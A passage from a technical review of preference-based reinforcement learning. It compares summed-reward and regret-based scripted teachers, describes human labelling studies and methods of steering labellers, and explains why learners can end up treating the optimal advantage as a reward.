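Other papers use related standards. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) checks whether the learned reward follows the "ground-truth task progress" along expert trajectories. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) grades vision models against "pseudo" ground-truth labels on 100 image pairs per task, and the second image is an improvement in half of the pairs. It counts "unsure" as "the first image is better", so a model that was always unsure would score 50%. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), an oracle's preferences also correct the model during training. If that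 oracle adds up the task reward, as oracles in this field usually do, the task reward shapes the labels too.

In PrefCLM, several language models each write a program that scores a whole clip, and a fusion rule combines the scores into one label. Wang and colleagues evaluate PrefCLM by comparing the agents it trains with agents taught by a scripted teacher, not by label agreement. They measure task return for locomotion and success rate for the robot arm. The PrefCLM agents did better on two of the three arm tasks, Button Press and Door Unlock, but not on locomotion.

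In one experiment, a cheetah trained with a different labeller ran on two legs, while the one trained by the scripted teacher hopped on its back leg. Wang and colleagues consider the two-legged run more natural and efficient, but neither quality raised its return. When policies are scored by the reward that made the scripted labels, a labeller with different and perhaps better preferences is at a disadvantage unless its labels are easier to learn from.

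### Other ways to score an agent

The most direct alternative is to have people judge the trained agents' behaviour, as Kim and colleagues did on the maze tasks. They paired trajectories from agents trained with different reward models, hid which model each came from, and chose the better one themselves. Across 40 trials, they preferred the Preference Transformer agents to those from both older models.

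Having people compare trained agents side by side takes much less of their time than labelling during training. A full episode of the simulated walker lasts 25 seconds, so 40 comparisons on each of nine tasks would take about two and a half hours. With only 40 comparisons, however, one method has to win at least 27 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In this case the judges had also written the labelling rules and designed the winning method. They skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, so the result does not show how often the agents failed. Comparing two agents also doesn't produce a number that another laboratory can compare with its own.

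Ratings avoid part of this problem. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a real robot arm fed ten people with a spoon, and they rated each policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which one it was. PrefCLM got higher satisfaction ratings than both a version with a single language model and a policy trained on the standard reward. Training took most of the time, because each method needed four rounds of about two hours for every participant. People may also use the scale differently, so ratings from different studies are hard to compare.

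Success rates are easy to compute once there is a test for success. They depend less than return does on the details of the reward, such as the points for bringing the gripper close to a button. But they only suit tasks with a clear end, and they ignore how the agent got there. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 60% of the time, but its average task return was −27, compared with 129 for the agent trained on the task reward.

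Researchers can score behaviour that has no end point by counting how often it occurs. Shin and colleagues used recordings of random movement to teach a cart to balance its pole, and the pole was upright and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. But each new behaviour needs its own count, and designing one is a smaller version of the reward-design problem that preference learning is meant to avoid. When six people taught the agent to circle a maze, Shin and colleagues judged the result by looking at the paths.

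Researchers can also measure how far the learned reward is from the task reward. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that do not affect which policy is best. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the task reward than rewards learned from noiseless ones over the states in the training data, but further from it over the states that the agents went on to visit. This method also needs a known task reward, so it still judges the result by the reward that the scripted teacher used to make the labels.

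Researchers can also test a reward model without a known reward function, by checking how many held-out human preferences it predicts correctly. At 3 to 5 seconds per pair, a person could label a test set the size of Tien and colleagues' in about two hours. Disagreement between people limits the accuracy a model can reach, and as the three robot tasks show, a model can score almost perfectly on such a test and still train a useless agent.

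The test becomes much stronger if some of its pairs include the trained agent's behaviour. On all three tasks, the learned reward ranked the bad agent above the good one, so a single comparison between them would have exposed the error. This comparison requires a competent agent or a demonstration, which may not exist for a task that nobody has solved.

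## Teachers that judge by regret instead of summed reward

A scripted teacher needs the task reward, but it does not have to sum it over a clip. Knox and colleagues wrote a second teacher that scores a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best behaviour available from the same states. They also wrote a learner that assumes the labels are based on regret. With two teachers and two learners, they could train a learner on labels that follow a different rule from the one it assumes. In B-Pref, only the Myopic teacher comes close to creating this mismatch.

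### The regret rule

Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that a perfect agent would still collect from state $s$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total it would collect if it had to take action $a$ first and could act perfectly afterwards. If $a$ is the best action, the two numbers are equal. Otherwise $Q^*$ is lower, and the gap is what the action cost. The regret of a segment is the sum of these costs:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

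The gap with its sign reversed, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, is the optimal advantage. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

The summed-reward model and the regret model differ only in the score that goes into the logistic function:

$$P_{\text{sum}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\Lambda\big(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^0)\big),$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\Lambda\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^0)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big).$$

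The segments change places in the second formula because less regret is better.

In a task without randomness, the values of all the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_1)-\big[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{H+1})\big].$$

The first term is the most an agent could have earned from the clip's first state. The bracket is what the clip earned plus the most an agent could still earn from the state where the clip stops. Regret therefore depends on the values of the first and last states as well as the partial return. If two clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, the state values don't affect the comparison, and both rules give the same preference. The rules can differ more when clips are shorter.

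### A cost of one point per step

Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a goal and loses 1 point at every step until it gets there. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. It does not reach the goal in either clip.

| | Clip A, towards the goal | Clip B, away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the start | −10 | −10 |
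| Clip's reward plus the best possible remainder | −2 − 8 = −10 | −2 − 12 = −14 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the summed-reward model gives each clip a 50% chance. The oracle teacher's label depends only on how its program breaks ties. A regret teacher with Bradley–Terry noise picks clip A 98% of the time, and one without noise always does. Each step away from the goal loses the agent 2 points, one for the step itself and one for the extra step it now has to take.

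In this task, if the agent never arrives in either of two full-length clips, the oracle teacher's label gives no information about which clip is better, although most people would clearly prefer one clip in many such pairs.

Knox and colleagues give a second example in which the two teachers prefer different clips. One clip ends before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash lies outside it, but the second has the lower regret. Kim and colleagues' toppling walker, which still earns reward for speed as it falls, is a similar case.

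A regret teacher also gives credit for a good recovery from a bad start. Suppose one clip begins with a walker on the ground, and the walker gets up as fast as its body allows and earns 15 points. Another begins with the walker upright and shows a slightly clumsy walk that earns 45 of a possible 48 points, with no lasting harm. The oracle teacher prefers the second clip by 30 points. The regret teacher prefers the first, because its regret is 0 and the second's is 3.

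If outcomes are random, $Q^*$ averages over them, so regret measures how good a decision was regardless of luck. The gamble described earlier is better than the safe choice if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. When the win is 11, a noiseless regret teacher prefers the gamble, even in a clip where the gamble lost. When the win is 9, the teacher prefers the safe choice, even over a clip where the gamble won. Its labels therefore show which action is better, unlike the oracle teacher's.

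Knox and colleagues prove this in general. Clips that contain only best actions have zero regret, so they tie for first place in the teacher's ranking. Together, these clips identify the best actions in every state, and so determine the best policies. The proof assumes that every possible pair of clips is labeled and that the learner knows the teacher's rule.

### Matched and mismatched scripted teachers

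The experiments used 100 randomly generated maps of a delivery task, in which an agent moves around a grid one cell at a time. Each clip showed three random moves from a random starting cell. The two teachers labelled the same pairs of clips, and at first each learner fitted a reward only to labels from the teacher it assumed. The researchers then computed the best policy for the learned reward and scored it by the task reward, with 0 for random moves and 1 for a perfect policy. They called a score above 0.9 near-optimal.

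The table shows the number of maps, out of 100, on which each matched pair reached that level.

| Labels | Regret teacher and regret learner | Summed teacher and summed learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Both learners had the right model of their teacher, so the gap reflects how informative the labels are and how well each learner uses them. The gap depends on clip length. Longer clips helped the summed-reward pair a lot when the labels had no noise, and at 20 steps the two pairs did about equally well. A longer clip contains more of the consequences of its early moves, so its partial return leaves less out. B-Pref's clips have 25 or 50 steps, which suggests that regret labels would have a smaller advantage there, although a step on a small grid covers more of the task than a step of a simulated walker.

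On maps with random outcomes, the summed pair sometimes failed completely. In one set of ten maps, an agent could leave by a safe exit with a reward of 50 or by a risky one with an equal chance of 1,000 or −50. The summed pair reached near-optimal performance on none of these maps, with or without label noise, while the regret pair did so on all ten. When the risky exit's possible rewards were 100 and −1,000, the summed pair failed on all ten maps without noise but succeeded on all ten with it.

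Knox and colleagues then trained each learner on the other teacher's answers. The table gives ranks because they published the scores as a plot and described the order in words.

| | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher sums the reward** | second | fourth |
| **Teacher judges by regret** | third | first |

In each row, the learner that shares the teacher's rule wins. A benchmark with only a summing teacher has only the first row, so its users would conclude that the regret learner is worse, even though the design of the test decides that result.

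The mismatch hurt the regret learner more than the summed-reward learner. This makes sense because the regret learner cannot represent a preference for good situations in themselves. In its model, at least one action in every state has zero regret, and clips can differ only in the regret of their actions. When a summing teacher prefers a clip because the agent was already somewhere rewarding, the regret learner has to attribute that preference to worse actions in the other clip. Knox and colleagues concede that learning with the regret model may be more sensitive to departures from its assumption, but they do not find this worrying because people do not appear to judge by summed reward.

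### Which rule people follow

To test this, Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people on one 10 × 10 delivery map. Reaching the destination gives a reward of +50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on a normal road and −2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which gives +1, or a roadblock, which gives −1.

The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They explained the rewards as dollar amounts, let the participants drive the van on practice maps, and then showed each participant 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They excluded 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Both rules heavily penalise a collision, so the second filter should not favour either rule. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs.

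Knox and colleagues used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted these labels, with the true reward multiplied by a fitted constant. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Model of the labeller | Loss per label |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix of regret's three parts | 0.548 |

A loss of 0.620 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 54% for the answer the person gave, and 0.573 to about 56%. The difference per label is small, but over 1,812 labels it makes the whole dataset roughly $10^{37}$ times as likely under the regret model, assuming the labels are independent. Neither model comes close to fully explaining people's answers, since even the regret model removes only about a sixth of the uncertainty of a coin flip.

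The third model in the table has a separate fitted weight for each part of regret: the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. If people judged exactly by regret, the weights would be in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1, and if they judged by summed reward, 0 : 1 : 0. The fitted ratio was −0.53 : 1 : 0.94. People gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the partial return, but adjusted for the value of the first state only about half as much as regret does. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

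The choice of pairs and the instructions may both have widened the gap between the models. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree, which would be rarer in a random sample. They also told participants that the goal was to maximise the van's financial outcome. The clips lasted only three steps and left out most of the trip. Somebody who judges them with the whole trip in mind will think about where the van ends up, which brings the answer closer to regret.

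The regret learner also learned better rewards, by a margin that depended on the number of labels. With about 180 labels or more, both learners always produced near-optimal policies, and the regret learner's average score was nearly always slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret learner produced near-optimal policies more often. The task reward is a fairer measure here than in most human studies because the researchers had taught it to the labellers.

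The summed learner reached this result only after changes to its training, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. Trained on the first 1,437 labels alone, it scored −12.7, much worse than random moves, while the regret learner scored 0.999. The researchers therefore collected a second batch in which some clips end early, and fixed the reward after the end of an episode at zero. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score returned to −12.7.

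### The cost of computing regret

The regret learner is much harder to build than the summed one. Regret depends on the best possible future under the reward that the learner is still estimating, so every change to that reward changes $V^*$ and $Q^*$. An exact method would have to solve the whole task again after each update. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation:

1. They generate many random reward functions and compute the best policy for each, which gave 70 different policies on the map that people labelled. They drop any policy that is also optimal for the true reward, so that the learner does not start with the answer.
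2. For each policy, they compute how much of each feature, such as brick cells or coins, the agent can expect to meet from every state onwards. These expected totals are called successor features.
3. Whenever the learner changes its reward weights, it multiplies them by these totals to get the value of every stored policy under the new reward. A smoothed maximum over the policies then stands in for $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

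The approximation requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The delivery task has six, but image-based tasks and most robot tasks have no such list. How to choose the policies for the first step is an open question, and the method is slower than summing. The loss was also unstable during training, so the researchers kept the reward with the lowest loss instead of the last one. They tested the method only in small grid worlds and left deep reinforcement learning to later work. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point to contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method by Joey Hejna and others, as one way to avoid recomputing optimal values as the reward changes. It starts from the regret model and learns a policy directly.

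A regret teacher is easier to build than a regret learner, because the teacher needs optimal values for only one reward, which the researcher already knows. B-Pref already trains an agent on the task reward to normalise its walking scores, and that agent's value estimates could supply $V^*$ at the start and end of each clip. Errors in those estimates would carry over into the teacher's labels, but researchers could test the second row of the two-by-two table on the standard robot tasks with little extra work.

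### When a summed learner gets regret labels

If people judge more by regret than by summed reward, most preference learners have been fitting the wrong model, yet many of them work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) explains why. Both models add up a number over the steps of each clip and pass the difference between the two totals through the logistic function. The number is $r(s,a)$ for a teacher that sums reward and $A^*(s,a)$ for one that judges by regret. Both are functions of state and action, so a flexible learner that assumes summed reward can fit either teacher. When the labels come from a regret teacher, it learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward.

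In the step-cost task, the true reward is −1 for every move. The optimal advantage is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away, so the summed learner would learn these values as its reward. An agent trained on them correctly walks to the goal.

This holds for any task if the learner finds $A^*$ exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and no action has more, so no policy can total more than zero. The policies that reach zero are those that always take a best action, and these are also the best policies for the true reward. The learned function is easy to train on because the agent can tell which action is best without looking ahead. The agent doesn't even need further training. It could take the action with the highest learned value in each state, which Knox and colleagues recommend as the simpler and more appropriate method.

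Errors in the learned function can break this result. Suppose the learner's estimates in the step-cost task are all 1.5 too high, an error that labels on equal-length clips cannot reveal. A move towards the goal is now worth 1.5 and a move away −0.5. An agent that maximises the sum of these values will step back and forth forever, earning 1 point every two steps, and never finish the task. An agent that takes the highest-valued action in each state still walks to the goal, because the error is the same for both actions.

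In 90 small grid worlds, the 2024 study shifted the learned values so that the best action in every state had a value of zero. Agents trained on the shifted values then behaved just like agents that took the highest-valued action directly. Without this correction, treating the learned advantage as a reward worked in tasks with variable episode lengths only if the training data included clips that end early, and even then performance was worse, though not disastrously.

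These results limit the harm that the usual assumption can do. A constant error is harmless on B-Pref's fixed-length episodes, and a neural network that takes the state and action as input should be able to represent the optimal advantage. A learner that assumes summed reward could therefore do well with a teacher that judges by regret. This combination may have ranked low in the 2022 experiment because the learner's six features describe the kind of cell an agent enters but not whether the move brings it closer to the destination. Weights on these features can represent the reward but not the advantage. The ranking might be different with a deep network, but measuring the remaining gap would require a test on a robot task.

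A learner that sums rewards also can't distinguish the two kinds of teacher from their labels. A regret teacher with a reward of −1 per step and a summing teacher with rewards of 0 and −2 answer every comparison the same way. The difference matters when the researcher treats the learned function as a description of what the person wants, or reuses it in a new environment, where the same reward leads to different advantages. If the goal moves in the step-cost task, a learned reward of −1 per step is still right, but the learned advantage sends the agent to the old location.

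### Steering people towards a rule

A researcher can try to change how people answer instead of changing the learner to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the same delivery task. They taught everybody the reward first, so that only how people turned it into preferences would change.

The first was to show people each clip's partial return or its regret, which the interface called the "opportunity cost", while they compared two clips. Partial return was shown to 39 people and regret to 43, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The interface needs the true reward to compute these numbers, so this tests the principle and is not a method for real tasks.

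The second approach was to train people, 10 in each group, to compute the partial return or the regret. They practised on pairs with feedback, then labelled 50 new pairs without help. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery task and then labelled clips from a different game, with a spaceship and different rewards.

The third changed only the question. The control group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return. The last nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

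The table shows how often people's answers matched the noiseless version of the target rule.

| Method | Summed reward: control | Summed reward: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

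People in the control groups matched regret more often than summed reward in all four experiments, by 7 to 15 points. This supports the 2022 result with new participants. Part of the gap may come from the task, because most moves carry the same penalty and the summed rule will often rate two clips as equal when people prefer one.

Steering people towards summed reward worked in every experiment, and the gains were large except when only the question changed. Steering them towards regret worked when they saw the numbers and, to a lesser extent, when they had trained on the same task, but it had no measurable effect in the other two experiments. People were already closer to regret, so there was less room to steer them further. Training them to compute it may also have tired them before the second game. The group trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than the group trained on summed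 reward, and rated itself worse at working out the score.

People also agreed more with the regret rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained to follow regret rated their agreement with it 6.3 on average, while those trained to follow summed reward could apply that rule but rated their agreement with it 4.2.

Better conformity usually led to better learned rewards, with one clear exception. People trained to follow summed reward matched the rule much more closely than the control group, yet the summed learner did comparatively poorly on their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed model's trouble identifying the reward. Even a teacher who follows the learner's rule exactly can give labels that contain too little information to identify the reward.

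In a version of the task with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the clip and where it ended, but it moved them significantly towards regret. The experiments on training and on questions had only 9 or 10 people per group, and the main statistical tests treat each label as a separate observation, so a few unusual participants could shift the results. Many people were also excluded for failing the comprehension tests, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment on questions.

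In the human test described earlier, *Residual Reward Models* also showed volunteers each clip's total reward. A similar display in the delivery task raised agreement with the summed rule by 27 points, so the interface may partly explain a small gap between human and scripted results in such a study.
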